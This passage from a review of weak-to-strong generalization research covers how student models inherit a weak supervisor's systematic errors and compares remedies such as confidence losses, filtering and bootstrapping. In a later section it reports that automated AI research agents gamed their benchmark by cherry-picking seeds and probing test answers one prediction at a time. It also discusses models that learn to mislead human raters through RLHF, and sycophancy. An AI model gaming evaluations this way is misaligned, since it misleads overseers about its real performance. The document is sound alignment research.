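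Yet a related idea did well in the automated research project of Wen and colleagues, where AI agents devised a method for selecting training examples. It scores each example both by whether its weak label can be predicted from the strong model's internal representation and by whether similar examples share that label. The method keeps the top-scoring half and reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. Selecting predictable labels makes sense, despite the apparent conflict with the appendix experiments, if the supervisor's errors were mostly scattered and its correct labels followed a pattern. If a supervisor mislabelled every long prompt, the same method might keep the mislabelled examples.

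I would not rely heavily on that 0.75, because the agents had unlimited access to their test scores. Wen and colleagues also tried to remove simple shortcuts from their datasets. In the coding data, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone. This makes the datasets a better test of weak supervision, but a less direct test of what happens when the errors can be predicted from an obvious cue.

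Another method from the same project comes closer to a defence against predictable errors. It records the strong model's answer to each example before any training on weak labels. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, using the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's answer, and whether the supervisor and strong model agree. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the corrected label falls back on the strong model's answer. The confidence loss instead relies on answers the strong model gives during training, when it may already have learned the supervisor's errors.

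This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, but nobody appears to have tested it on errors planted to be easy to copy. It can help only if the strong model starts with usable preferences. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a helpfulness dataset with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and their production training system, the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw those preferences out, because they asked only for a one-token choice between two replies and did not let the model reason first.

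## Systematic errors from spurious correlations and shifted data

Burns and colleagues planted the errors in those experiments, but a supervisor can also learn predictable errors from its own training data. Most photographs of cows are taken on grass, and most photographs of camels are taken in deserts. A model trained on such photographs can score well by using the background, but may call a cow on a beach a camel. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, because it holds for most of the training data but doesn't determine which animal is in the photograph. Researchers call the examples that break the pattern the minority group.

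Although a background is easy to recognize, whether a student inherits errors like these depends on the student's own features and on which examples the supervisor labels.

### When the supervisor labels a different mix of data

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a weak supervisor whose training data has a different share of minority examples from the data it labels for the student. The theory covers regression, where answers are numbers, and treats finetuning as fitting a linear layer on pretrained features. Core features, such as the animal in a photo, determine the answer, while group features only show whether the background is typical.

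Let *s* be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, *u* the share in the student's, and *t* the share in the test set. The result is simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and its features for the background have nothing in common with the supervisor's. The squared errors are then proportional to

supervisor: *k* + *D*(*t* − *s*)²

student: 1 + *D*(*u* − *s*)²

Here *k* is at least 2 and grows with the number of features the supervisor uses to represent the background. *D* measures how differently the supervisor represents the two groups. Both errors share a factor that grows with the noise in the supervisor's training labels and shrinks as its training set gets larger.

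If minority examples make up the same share of the supervisor's training data and the weakly labelled data, the second term in the student's error disappears and the student outperforms its supervisor. The student also handles the background better, because its error no longer depends on the share of minority examples in the test set. If the two shares differ, the student has extra error proportional to the squared difference. More weak labels don't reduce this error, because the supervisor's estimates remain most accurate for the average background in its own training data, however many examples it labels from a different mix.

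The table shows an invented case with *k* = 2, *D* = 20, *s* = 0.4 and a balanced test set, where the supervisor's error is 2.2.

| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

The formula probably exaggerates the penalty, though. A balanced test set is half majority and half minority, so the error on it should be the average of the errors on the two groups. In this example, the formula puts the supervisor's errors on the two groups at 5.2 and 9.2, which average 7.2, but puts its error on the balanced set at only 2.2. The proof appears to treat a larger minority share as a small shift in every input's background, when it should treat it as a change in the mix of two separate groups.

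Recalculating the last row with a true mixture, for a one-dimensional background feature that the student's features miss, gives errors of about 1.3 for the student and 2.1 for the supervisor. The penalty still grows with the squared difference, but in this simple case the student always has a lower error than the supervisor on a balanced test. These results are reasoned from the paper's definitions, not taken from a published correction. They make the theory more convincing about the direction of the effect than about whether the gain can vanish completely, so the conclusions have to depend more on the experiments.

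### Why the student's own features matter

In the general version of the result, a student inherits more of the supervisor's error when the two models represent the background in similar ways. Liu and colleagues give an intuition for why the representations might differ. A strong model that learned in pretraining where cows and camels live can represent "typical background" simply, but a weaker model may have to rely on something more complicated, such as counting which backgrounds appear most often. The student then can't reproduce this more complicated pattern in the weak labels, so it doesn't inherit that part of the supervisor's error.

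Students inherit only the systematic errors that their own features can express. If a student can represent everything its supervisor can, as with the linear probes on SciQ, this limit no longer protects it from the supervisor's errors.

The theory also covers a fairly mild kind of systematic error. Liu and colleagues prove that their supervisor would be exactly right with unlimited training data, whatever the minority share. It makes errors because its labels are few and noisy, and these errors affect unusual inputs most. A person with a firm misconception could keep it however much data they saw, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a student would escape it.

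### Results on biased image sets

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets. Waterbirds links types of bird to land or water backgrounds, BFFHQ links age to gender in photographs of faces, and ImageNet-9 links nine classes of object to backgrounds. They made the fourth, BG-COCO, by pairing cats mostly with indoor backgrounds and dogs mostly with outdoor ones. Minority images, which break these links, made up 5% of the original training sets for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% for BFFHQ and none for ImageNet-9. The researchers formed ten pairs of supervisor and student from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer.

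When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor had trained on the original biased data, raising the share to one half reduced the gain in 32 of 40. The supervisor and the test set stayed the same, so the student itself became less accurate. If the supervisor is biased, balancing the student's data adds more of the examples that the supervisor is least able to label, and can make the student worse.

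### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to mark which examples belong to the minority group. After ordinary training on weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student's prediction has the lowest entropy and retrain the student on the weak labels for those examples alone. They replace cross-entropy with a generalized version,

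(1 − *c*^*g*)/*g*

where *c* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and *g* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *g* approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, each label's pull on the student is the ordinary pull multiplied by *c*^*g*. With *g* at 0.7, the highest value they tried, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.95 keeps about 96% of its pull, but one at 0.05 keeps only 12%. Like the auxiliary confidence loss, this gives the student's opinion more weight when it disagrees with its supervisor.

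The table shows the average relative improvement over naive finetuning, in per cent. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. The worst group is the combination of label and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, biased student data: average | Same: worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced student data: average | Same: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
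| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | – | 11.2 | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased, most of the benefit came from choosing confident examples. Retraining on all the data lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by one point or less.

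These gains may be somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues searched over up to 14 combinations of settings and set aside some of the balanced test data for validation when needed. If they used the true labels in that data to choose the settings, a developer without true labels might do worse. They also searched a narrower range when the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, which a developer could do only if they knew where the bias lay.

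The auxiliary confidence loss was a baseline only on Waterbirds, where retraining beat it in both set-ups, by 5.2 and 5.9 percentage points of relative improvement in average accuracy. Subtracting retraining's lead from the figures in the Waterbirds row suggests that the confidence loss still helped. If both averages cover the same model pairs, it improved average accuracy over naive finetuning by only 1% to 2%, but worst-group accuracy by about 6% with the balanced supervisor and 29% with the biased one. This is some of the better evidence that the loss can protect a student from errors tied to a visible cue, although it comes from one dataset and Liu and colleagues tuned the loss's weight too.

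They did not compare early stopping. They mention only that a student with less concentrated features would need it, because such a student could overfit to the noise in the weak labels.

### When confidence marks a learned error

Retraining on confident examples works only if the student is confident for the right reasons. Liu and colleagues found that, with a biased supervisor and balanced data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and that supervisor and student were nearly always right on them. This makes sense if the student uses both the animal and the background as cues. The two point to the same answer in a typical photograph but conflict in an unusual one, which leaves the student unsure.

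A student that has thoroughly learned its supervisor's errors won't be unsure about them. Suppose it has trained long enough to match how often each weak label occurs. On questions where 10% of the labels are wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. On questions where 90% are wrong, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the filter can't tell them apart. It first discards questions on which the labels are almost evenly split. (This is reasoning from the loss, not a measurement.)

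The generalized loss doesn't help at that point either, because the student now agrees with the wrong labels, so they keep nearly all their influence on training. If a supervisor were wrong on every long question, neither part of the remedy would remove that error once the student had learned it. The image results look better than this, probably because the supervisors were inconsistent on minority examples or because the students had not fully learned the supervisors' errors.

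### The confidence loss and bootstrapping on unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also make systematic errors because the examples it labels come from a different source than the ones it learned from. For example, a radiologist may misread scans from an unfamiliar machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had them label corrupted ones. On 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

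They then compared the confidence loss and bootstrapping with naive finetuning on three datasets with natural shifts: animals photographed by new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from different years. AlexNet supervised a much stronger vision model. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Ceiling |
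|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 74.5 |

On the shifted images, PGR averaged only 1.8% for naive finetuning, 2.8% with the confidence loss and 6.7% with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping did better than the confidence loss on all three shifted datasets but worse on ordinary ImageNet. Neither method enabled the student to outperform its supervisor on the satellite images.

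The results for text were less favourable to both remedies. Jeon and colleagues tested three pairs of models on product reviews from new reviewers and two on medical exam questions from another country. Each remedy beat naive finetuning in only one of the five cases. The confidence loss did so on the medical questions, with an accuracy of 26.3% against 26.0%. Bootstrapping did so on the reviews, by an even smaller margin.

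Jeon and colleagues did not sort the supervisors' errors, so it is hard to say how predictable they were. Some must have been specific to individual supervisors, since copies of the same supervisor trained from different random starting points varied much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data. The paper's method, RAVEN, uses this variation by learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors. With three supervisors, it reached an average PGR of 16.1% on the shifted images. But RAVEN begins with examples on which all the supervisors agree, and this selection would not remove an error they all share.

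### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Some confident errors do not come from the supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measure how often a student is confidently wrong on examples where its supervisor was close to undecided, which they call blind spots. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure uses only the two models' confidence and is not evidence that the student intends to deceive.

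A 3-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on two sets of paired replies, in which people had marked the safer or better reply. A model's confidence in a reply depends on the probability it assigns to that text compared with the alternative. The supervisor learned either by supervised finetuning (SFT), which means imitating the preferred replies, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student learned from the supervisor's choices, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

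The paper also reports a broader measure that adds cases in which the supervisor was confidently wrong too. Subtracting the narrower measure from the broader one separates the two kinds of case. The table gives each kind as a share of all the student's errors. A model is "confidently wrong" when it gives the better reply a score below 0.25.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student confidently wrong, supervisor unsure | Both confidently wrong |
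|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 7.3% | 22.7% |

In six of the eight cases, the second kind was more common. One would expect this if students inherit confident errors, though two models can also make the same mistake independently. In the other two cases, most of the confident errors were in blind spots, and the student had learned by reinforcement learning.

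In a supervisor's blind spots, a soft label near one half does little to correct the student. The auxiliary confidence loss could then preserve mistakes from the student's own training as well as those it copied from the supervisor.

Osooli and colleagues found that blind-spot errors were most closely associated with the variance of the student's confidence scores. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight cases and 0.89 with the most extreme case excluded. They suggest using this variance as an early warning. Part of the association may be automatic, because a model whose scores spread further from 0.5 has more chances to be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues did not test whether reducing the variance reduces the errors.

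Another reason for caution is that the students chose the wrong reply on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, which by this measure is close to guessing. Also, for the extreme case in the table, the paper's supplement lists a standard deviation of 0.117 for the student's confidence, which is too small to be compatible with the number of confident errors the paper reports. The split between the two kinds of error is worth measuring in better students, but these figures are weak evidence of how often either kind occurs in practice.

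### Filters based on the supervisor's confidence

Another approach is to remove bad labels before the student sees them. The simplest filter keeps the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, and it has the same weakness as a filter based on the student's confidence. *Trust Functions* compares this simple filter with the paper's own, which uses the supervisor's internal activations to assess labels. The researchers trained their filter's predictor on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested it on the supervisors' own errors in five other sets of multiple-choice questions.

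Across eight pairs of models, choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence raised the student's accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points over choosing them at random, while the activation-based filter raised it by 2.4 points (both averages calculated from the paper's results). In the most striking case, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one. The student reached 74.7% accuracy with random selection, 75.1% with selection by confidence, 80.9% with the activation-based filter and 81.2% when trained on ground truth.

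The activation-based filter's advantage over the simple confidence filter was smaller in two cases. Showing the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence raised the confidence filter's average gain to 1.5 points. The gaps were also smaller on competition mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor scored 26.0% with random selection, 25.6% with the confidence filter and 26.6% with the activation-based filter.

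The activation-based filter could catch some of the supervisor's confident errors, because the supervisor's activations may contain information that its answers don't. But the filter's predictor has to learn from correct labels on a similar task, and *Trust Functions* reports that it works less well when the task format changes. The filter may therefore be hardest to use on tasks that people can't check.

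Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, score the supervisor's answers without correct labels. The supervisor answers each mathematics question ten times, and they keep the questions on which its most common answer appears often enough. The student trains on these and then answers the discarded questions, and they add its consistent answers to the training set. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the combined set.

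On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method produced large gains. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

| Supervisor → student | Naive | After filtering | After adding the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | 75.2 (7%) | 80.3 (99%) | 81.5 (121%) |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | 62.4 (51%) | 71.1 (83%) | 72.9 (90%) |

Filtering too strictly made students worse, because consistent answers come mostly from easy questions. On a harder mathematics set, stricter thresholds lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's own answers restored some of the lost variety. They also needed a consistency filter, because adding all of them never improved accuracy and usually lowered it. This may partly explain why relabelling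 helped Shi and colleagues but not EleutherAI, which had the student relabel the whole training set.

Again, the errors were the supervisor's natural ones, and Shi and colleagues did not compare their method with the confidence loss, early stopping or bootstrapping through intermediate models. Checking for consistency works well against random errors, which tend to differ between attempts. But a supervisor that makes a systematic error on a type of problem may give the same wrong answer in all ten attempts, and the filter would keep that answer and treat it as one of the most reliable labels.

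## Whether small models and people make predictable errors

Nearly all the gains reported so far came from students supervised by small models. How far those gains will carry over to human supervision depends on which mistakes small models make and whether people make the same kind. The evidence on small models is fairly encouraging, but the evidence on people is thinner, and some of it is discouraging.

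### Larger students copy fewer of a small model's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated their supervisors' wrong answers less often than smaller students did. One would expect the opposite, since a larger network has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The students were still trained to imitate the supervisor, and early stopping did not contribute to this result. The trend also held when the researchers used cross-entropy instead of accuracy, so it doesn't come only from answers close to the cutoff.

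On a yes/no question that the supervisor gets wrong, a student that disagrees must be right, so the student's rate of agreement on such questions is one minus its accuracy. The finding that larger students imitate fewer errors therefore means only that they are more accurate on those questions. It doesn't show that they can't represent the errors. Their tendency to give the right answers may be strong enough that training ends before the labels override it.

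A fairer measure uses only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the strong ceiling gets right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. If all the tasks were yes/no questions, as in the 2023 experiments, the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%, even though they were trained with the auxiliary confidence loss. Some of these will be the students' own mistakes, so 28.1% is an upper estimate of how often they copied the supervisor. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceilings, which gives a PGR of 0.46.

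The same paper asks whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree often by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

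similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also uses the models' probabilities, so a near tie doesn't count as a full disagreement. Similarity before training correlated at −0.85 with the student's later gain, but much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. After controlling for the gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

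Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be inflated, mainly because of pretraining. Their student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which could make human supervisors easier to imitate, but nothing in pretraining taught them to predict a smaller model's answers. Small supervisors could become easier to imitate too if pretraining data comes to include a lot of their output.

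### Why a student may fail to fit its supervisor's errors

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the clearest account of how a student can profit from failing to imitate. They call the student's remaining error on the weak labels its misfit, and prove that

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared differences. In the proof, the functions the student could learn form a region of space, and the supervisor's function lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the truth lies inside it, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality.

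A hypothetical supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which 1 comes from a pattern the student can represent and 4 from an unrelated pattern it can't. The student copies the first pattern and misses the second, so its misfit is 4 and its error is 1. If extra capacity lets the student represent both patterns, it copies both, and its misfit falls to 0 while its error rises to 5.

The theorem's convexity assumption holds when training changes only the final linear layer of a network, but generally not when it changes every layer. The theorem also assumes that the student reaches the minimum of its loss on the weak labels. Early stopping ends training before that point, and the confidence loss changes the objective, so the theorem does not cover the disagreement they create. That disagreement is not evidence of improvement by itself, because a student that answered at random would also have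 a large misfit.

With limited data, the inequality gains an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving the term takes 16 times as many labels. Another term accounts for cases where the student can only approximate the truth. Even so, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result, again under certain assumptions, to losses that compare probability distributions. For classification, it derives upper and lower limits on the student's error and on its calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. These limits depend on the supervisor. The paper concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train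 too long on the supervisor's labels.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tests its idea that a student corrects a mistake when copying it would cause errors on similar inputs. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it would then learn nothing about reviews that contain neither.

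The paper instead trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The table gives each class's worst result from five training runs.

| True class of review | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with the weak labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The student removed most of the errors on negative reviews and none on positive ones. The paper also estimated how closely the mislabelled reviews were connected, through paraphrases, to correctly labelled ones, and scored the connection at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The student therefore did better where more mislabelled reviews had correctly labelled neighbours, as the theory predicts. But two classes provide little evidence, and the search for weak connections was only approximate.

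Here too, how predictable an error is depends on the student. If the supervisor mislabels reviews that contain the word *incredible*, a word counter can learn that pattern easily, but it is harder to learn for a classifier that sees only a summary of each review's meaning. A large language model finetuned in full can probably use either the words or the meaning.

### A strong enough student may learn the errors anyway

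If students are protected because they can't fit their supervisor's mistakes, the protection should disappear as students improve. A sufficiently capable student will be able to model the supervisor accurately and, with enough data, its model of the supervisor will fit the labels better than the correct answers do.

The student may need a lot of spare capacity before this happens. A supervisor's answers depend on the details of its weights and training, and reproducing those answers could be harder than learning the task. Students of intermediate strength may therefore know the right answers but be unable to model the supervisor. Agreement with the supervisor's errors would then fall as students grew, and later rise again. The 2023 trend could be the initial fall. Nobody seems to have observed the later rise, so the student size at which it would begin is a guess.

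One response is to limit the total influence of the weak labels, by making each new label count for less than the one before. Merely giving every label a smaller fixed weight only delays imitation. Suppose that all the labels together can never count for more than 100 full ones. In the earlier example where errors covered 1% of inputs, copying gained 0.056 nats per label, so its total advantage would stop at 5.6 nats. A student that started out considering the truth more than about 270 times as likely as imitation would never switch. (This is reasoning, not a published result.)

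Early stopping is a rough version of the same idea, because it too limits how far the labels can move the student. Both methods limit what the student learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones, and setting the limit well requires some idea of how far to trust the supervisor.

### Choosing supervisors by the errors a student inherits

A developer with several possible supervisors could try to pick the one whose mistakes the student is least able to copy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* works out what this would take for students that fit a linear model to fixed features. In the simplest case, the supervisor's squared error splits into a part the student inherits and a part it filters out, and

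student error = *A* + inherited part

where *A* is the error the student would have after training on the truth. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than *A*. When *A* is zero, the filtered part is the misfit.

In two cases constructed in the paper, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the larger error lies in a direction the student can represent. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All the experiments are synthetic, and they don't establish how often real supervisors behave this way.

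A developer can't work out the inherited part by analysing unlabelled data or weak labels alone. The paper gives an example with two possible truths that would produce exactly the same weak labels and the same trained student. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's under one truth (4.25 against 3.25) and lower under the other (8.25 against 11.25). These four figures are calculated from the paper's example, which gives the changes of +1 and −3.

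A small number of correct labels helps a lot, because the developer only has to learn how the candidate students differ. With five supervisors, the developer estimates at most four quantities, however many features the student has. If the true labels lie between −1 and 1, the paper's bound implies that 100 correct labels would limit the expected loss from imperfect weights to at most 0.04 in squared error.

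Weighting supervisors differently cannot remove an error they all share. Because the weights add up to one, the weighted average keeps the shared error in full, and the supervisors' disagreements don't reveal it. This could become more of a problem with AI supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike* compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

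Language models that judge other models' answers also have a predictable bias toward models that make the same mistakes they do. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and the more capable Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers found this bias in all nine judges, even after controlling for accuracy.

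### What the best methods of 2026 suggest about small supervisors

Wen and colleagues' automated research project gives some indirect evidence about the mistakes of one small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

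The best method that the post describes in detail scored 0.93 and gets much of its information from the student's own consistency. If reply A is better than reply B, the model should give the same verdict when the two appear in the opposite order. The method has three main steps:

1. It searches the student's internal activations for a direction that gives consistent verdicts, without using any labels. The weak labels then settle which end of this direction means "better".
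2. It briefly trains the student on weak labels, giving more weight to those that agree with the direction it found.
3. It makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent, again without labels.

The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way. The supervisor's individual mistakes have much less influence than in naive finetuning, which is an advantage if the student's most consistent direction is the right one. But a direction can be consistent without tracking the truth. A preference for the longer reply is consistent, since swapping two replies doesn't change which is longer. A good prediction of what a human rater would choose, as in the human simulator discussed earlier, is also consistent.

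Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.62, gives more evidence about the errors themselves. It measures how far the student's loss on each label falls during training, keeps the labels whose loss falls a lot, and softens the 40% whose loss falls least, on the theory that an unlearnable label is probably noise. If the supervisor's mistakes had followed an easy pattern, this rule would have tended to keep them. Its success suggests that this supervisor's mistakes were mostly hard to learn, as does the success of the agents' method for selecting labels that similar examples share.

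These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because some agents exploited their unlimited access to test results. They tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, or worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers also tested two methods on new data. The best method worked on both mathematics and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's initial answers were much worse. The method that had scored 0.78 gave no clear gain when tested with Anthropic's production system.

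### Predictable errors in human judgement

People make both random and predictable errors. A tired or hurried rater makes mistakes on questions that have little in common, so the mistakes look random to a student model given only the question. A rater who is swayed by flattery consistently overrates flattering replies, which are easy to recognise. Adding more raters reduces only the random errors. If five raters are each wrong on 30% of questions, their majority is wrong on about 16% when their errors are independent, but on 30% when they are all wrong on the same questions.

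Several studies have measured the second kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people choosing between two replies were more likely to pick one that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in replies with a more assertive tone. *Great Models Think Alike* notes that AI judges tend to favour wordy answers and that human annotators sometimes share such biases. Length is the least clear case, because longer answers are often better.

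These biases may also grow during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The weak-to-strong experiments don't capture this effect because their supervisors label a fixed set of examples. In real training, raters see answers from a model that has already been trained to win approval.

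A bias doesn't have to be large to do damage, and how much it does depends on how hard the question is. Suppose that a worse reply gains 0.5 in log-odds from being longer. If raters would otherwise pick the better reply 80% of the time, the bias brings this down to 71%, and a student that learns the majority view still gets the right answer. If they would have picked it 60% of the time, the figure falls to 48%, and the student learns the wrong answer. A bias of this size reverses the majority wherever unbiased raters would be right less than 62% of the time. (This too is reasoning, not a measurement.)

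So human biases may do little lasting harm on easy questions. But alignment researchers worry about work that people can barely judge, where even unbiased raters would do little better than chance. On such work, a slight preference for confident or agreeable answers could determine most of the labels.

### Whether pretraining on human text helps or hurts

Human writing contains many examples of people being impressed by confidence and pleased by agreement, so a model pretrained on it probably needs very few labels to recognise the pattern. It should need far more to learn that a particular half-billion-parameter model fails on certain science questions. If so, students supervised by people will start copying their supervisors' errors sooner than the students in the 2023 experiments did, and early stopping and the confidence loss will have less time to work.

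The same writing also contains corrections, arguments and descriptions of these biases. A model may therefore represent the truth clearly and separately represent "what a hurried rater would say". A method that can tell the two apart could use this, but ordinary training on the rater's labels would still reward the rater's answer wherever it conflicts with the truth.

Another advantage of human biases is that people can often name them. Burns and colleagues point out that most research on biased training data deals with known biases, while weak-to-strong training is harder because nobody knows in advance where the supervisor is wrong. A developer who suspects a preference for longer replies can compare replies of equal length, or check whether the student's verdict changes when someone pads an answer without improving it. These checks won't help with biases nobody has thought of, which are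 likely to be more common on unfamiliar tasks.

No published study appears to have tested the confidence loss, early stopping or bootstrapping with people as the weak supervisors. The reward modeling task in the 2023 paper comes closest because its data consists of human choices, but it treated those choices as the ground truth. A student that shared the raters' preference for confident replies would have scored as correct. The task's low PGR therefore doesn't show whether students can avoid human errors.

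Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model, to check whether results with small model supervisors also hold for people. Adults with too little time or background knowledge could also supervise it, on questions with known answers. Researchers could train one copy of the strong model on the people's labels and another on equally accurate labels with random errors. The gap between the two copies would show how much of the damage comes from the pattern in human mistakes. Repeating both runs with each remedy would show whether that remedy narrows the gap.
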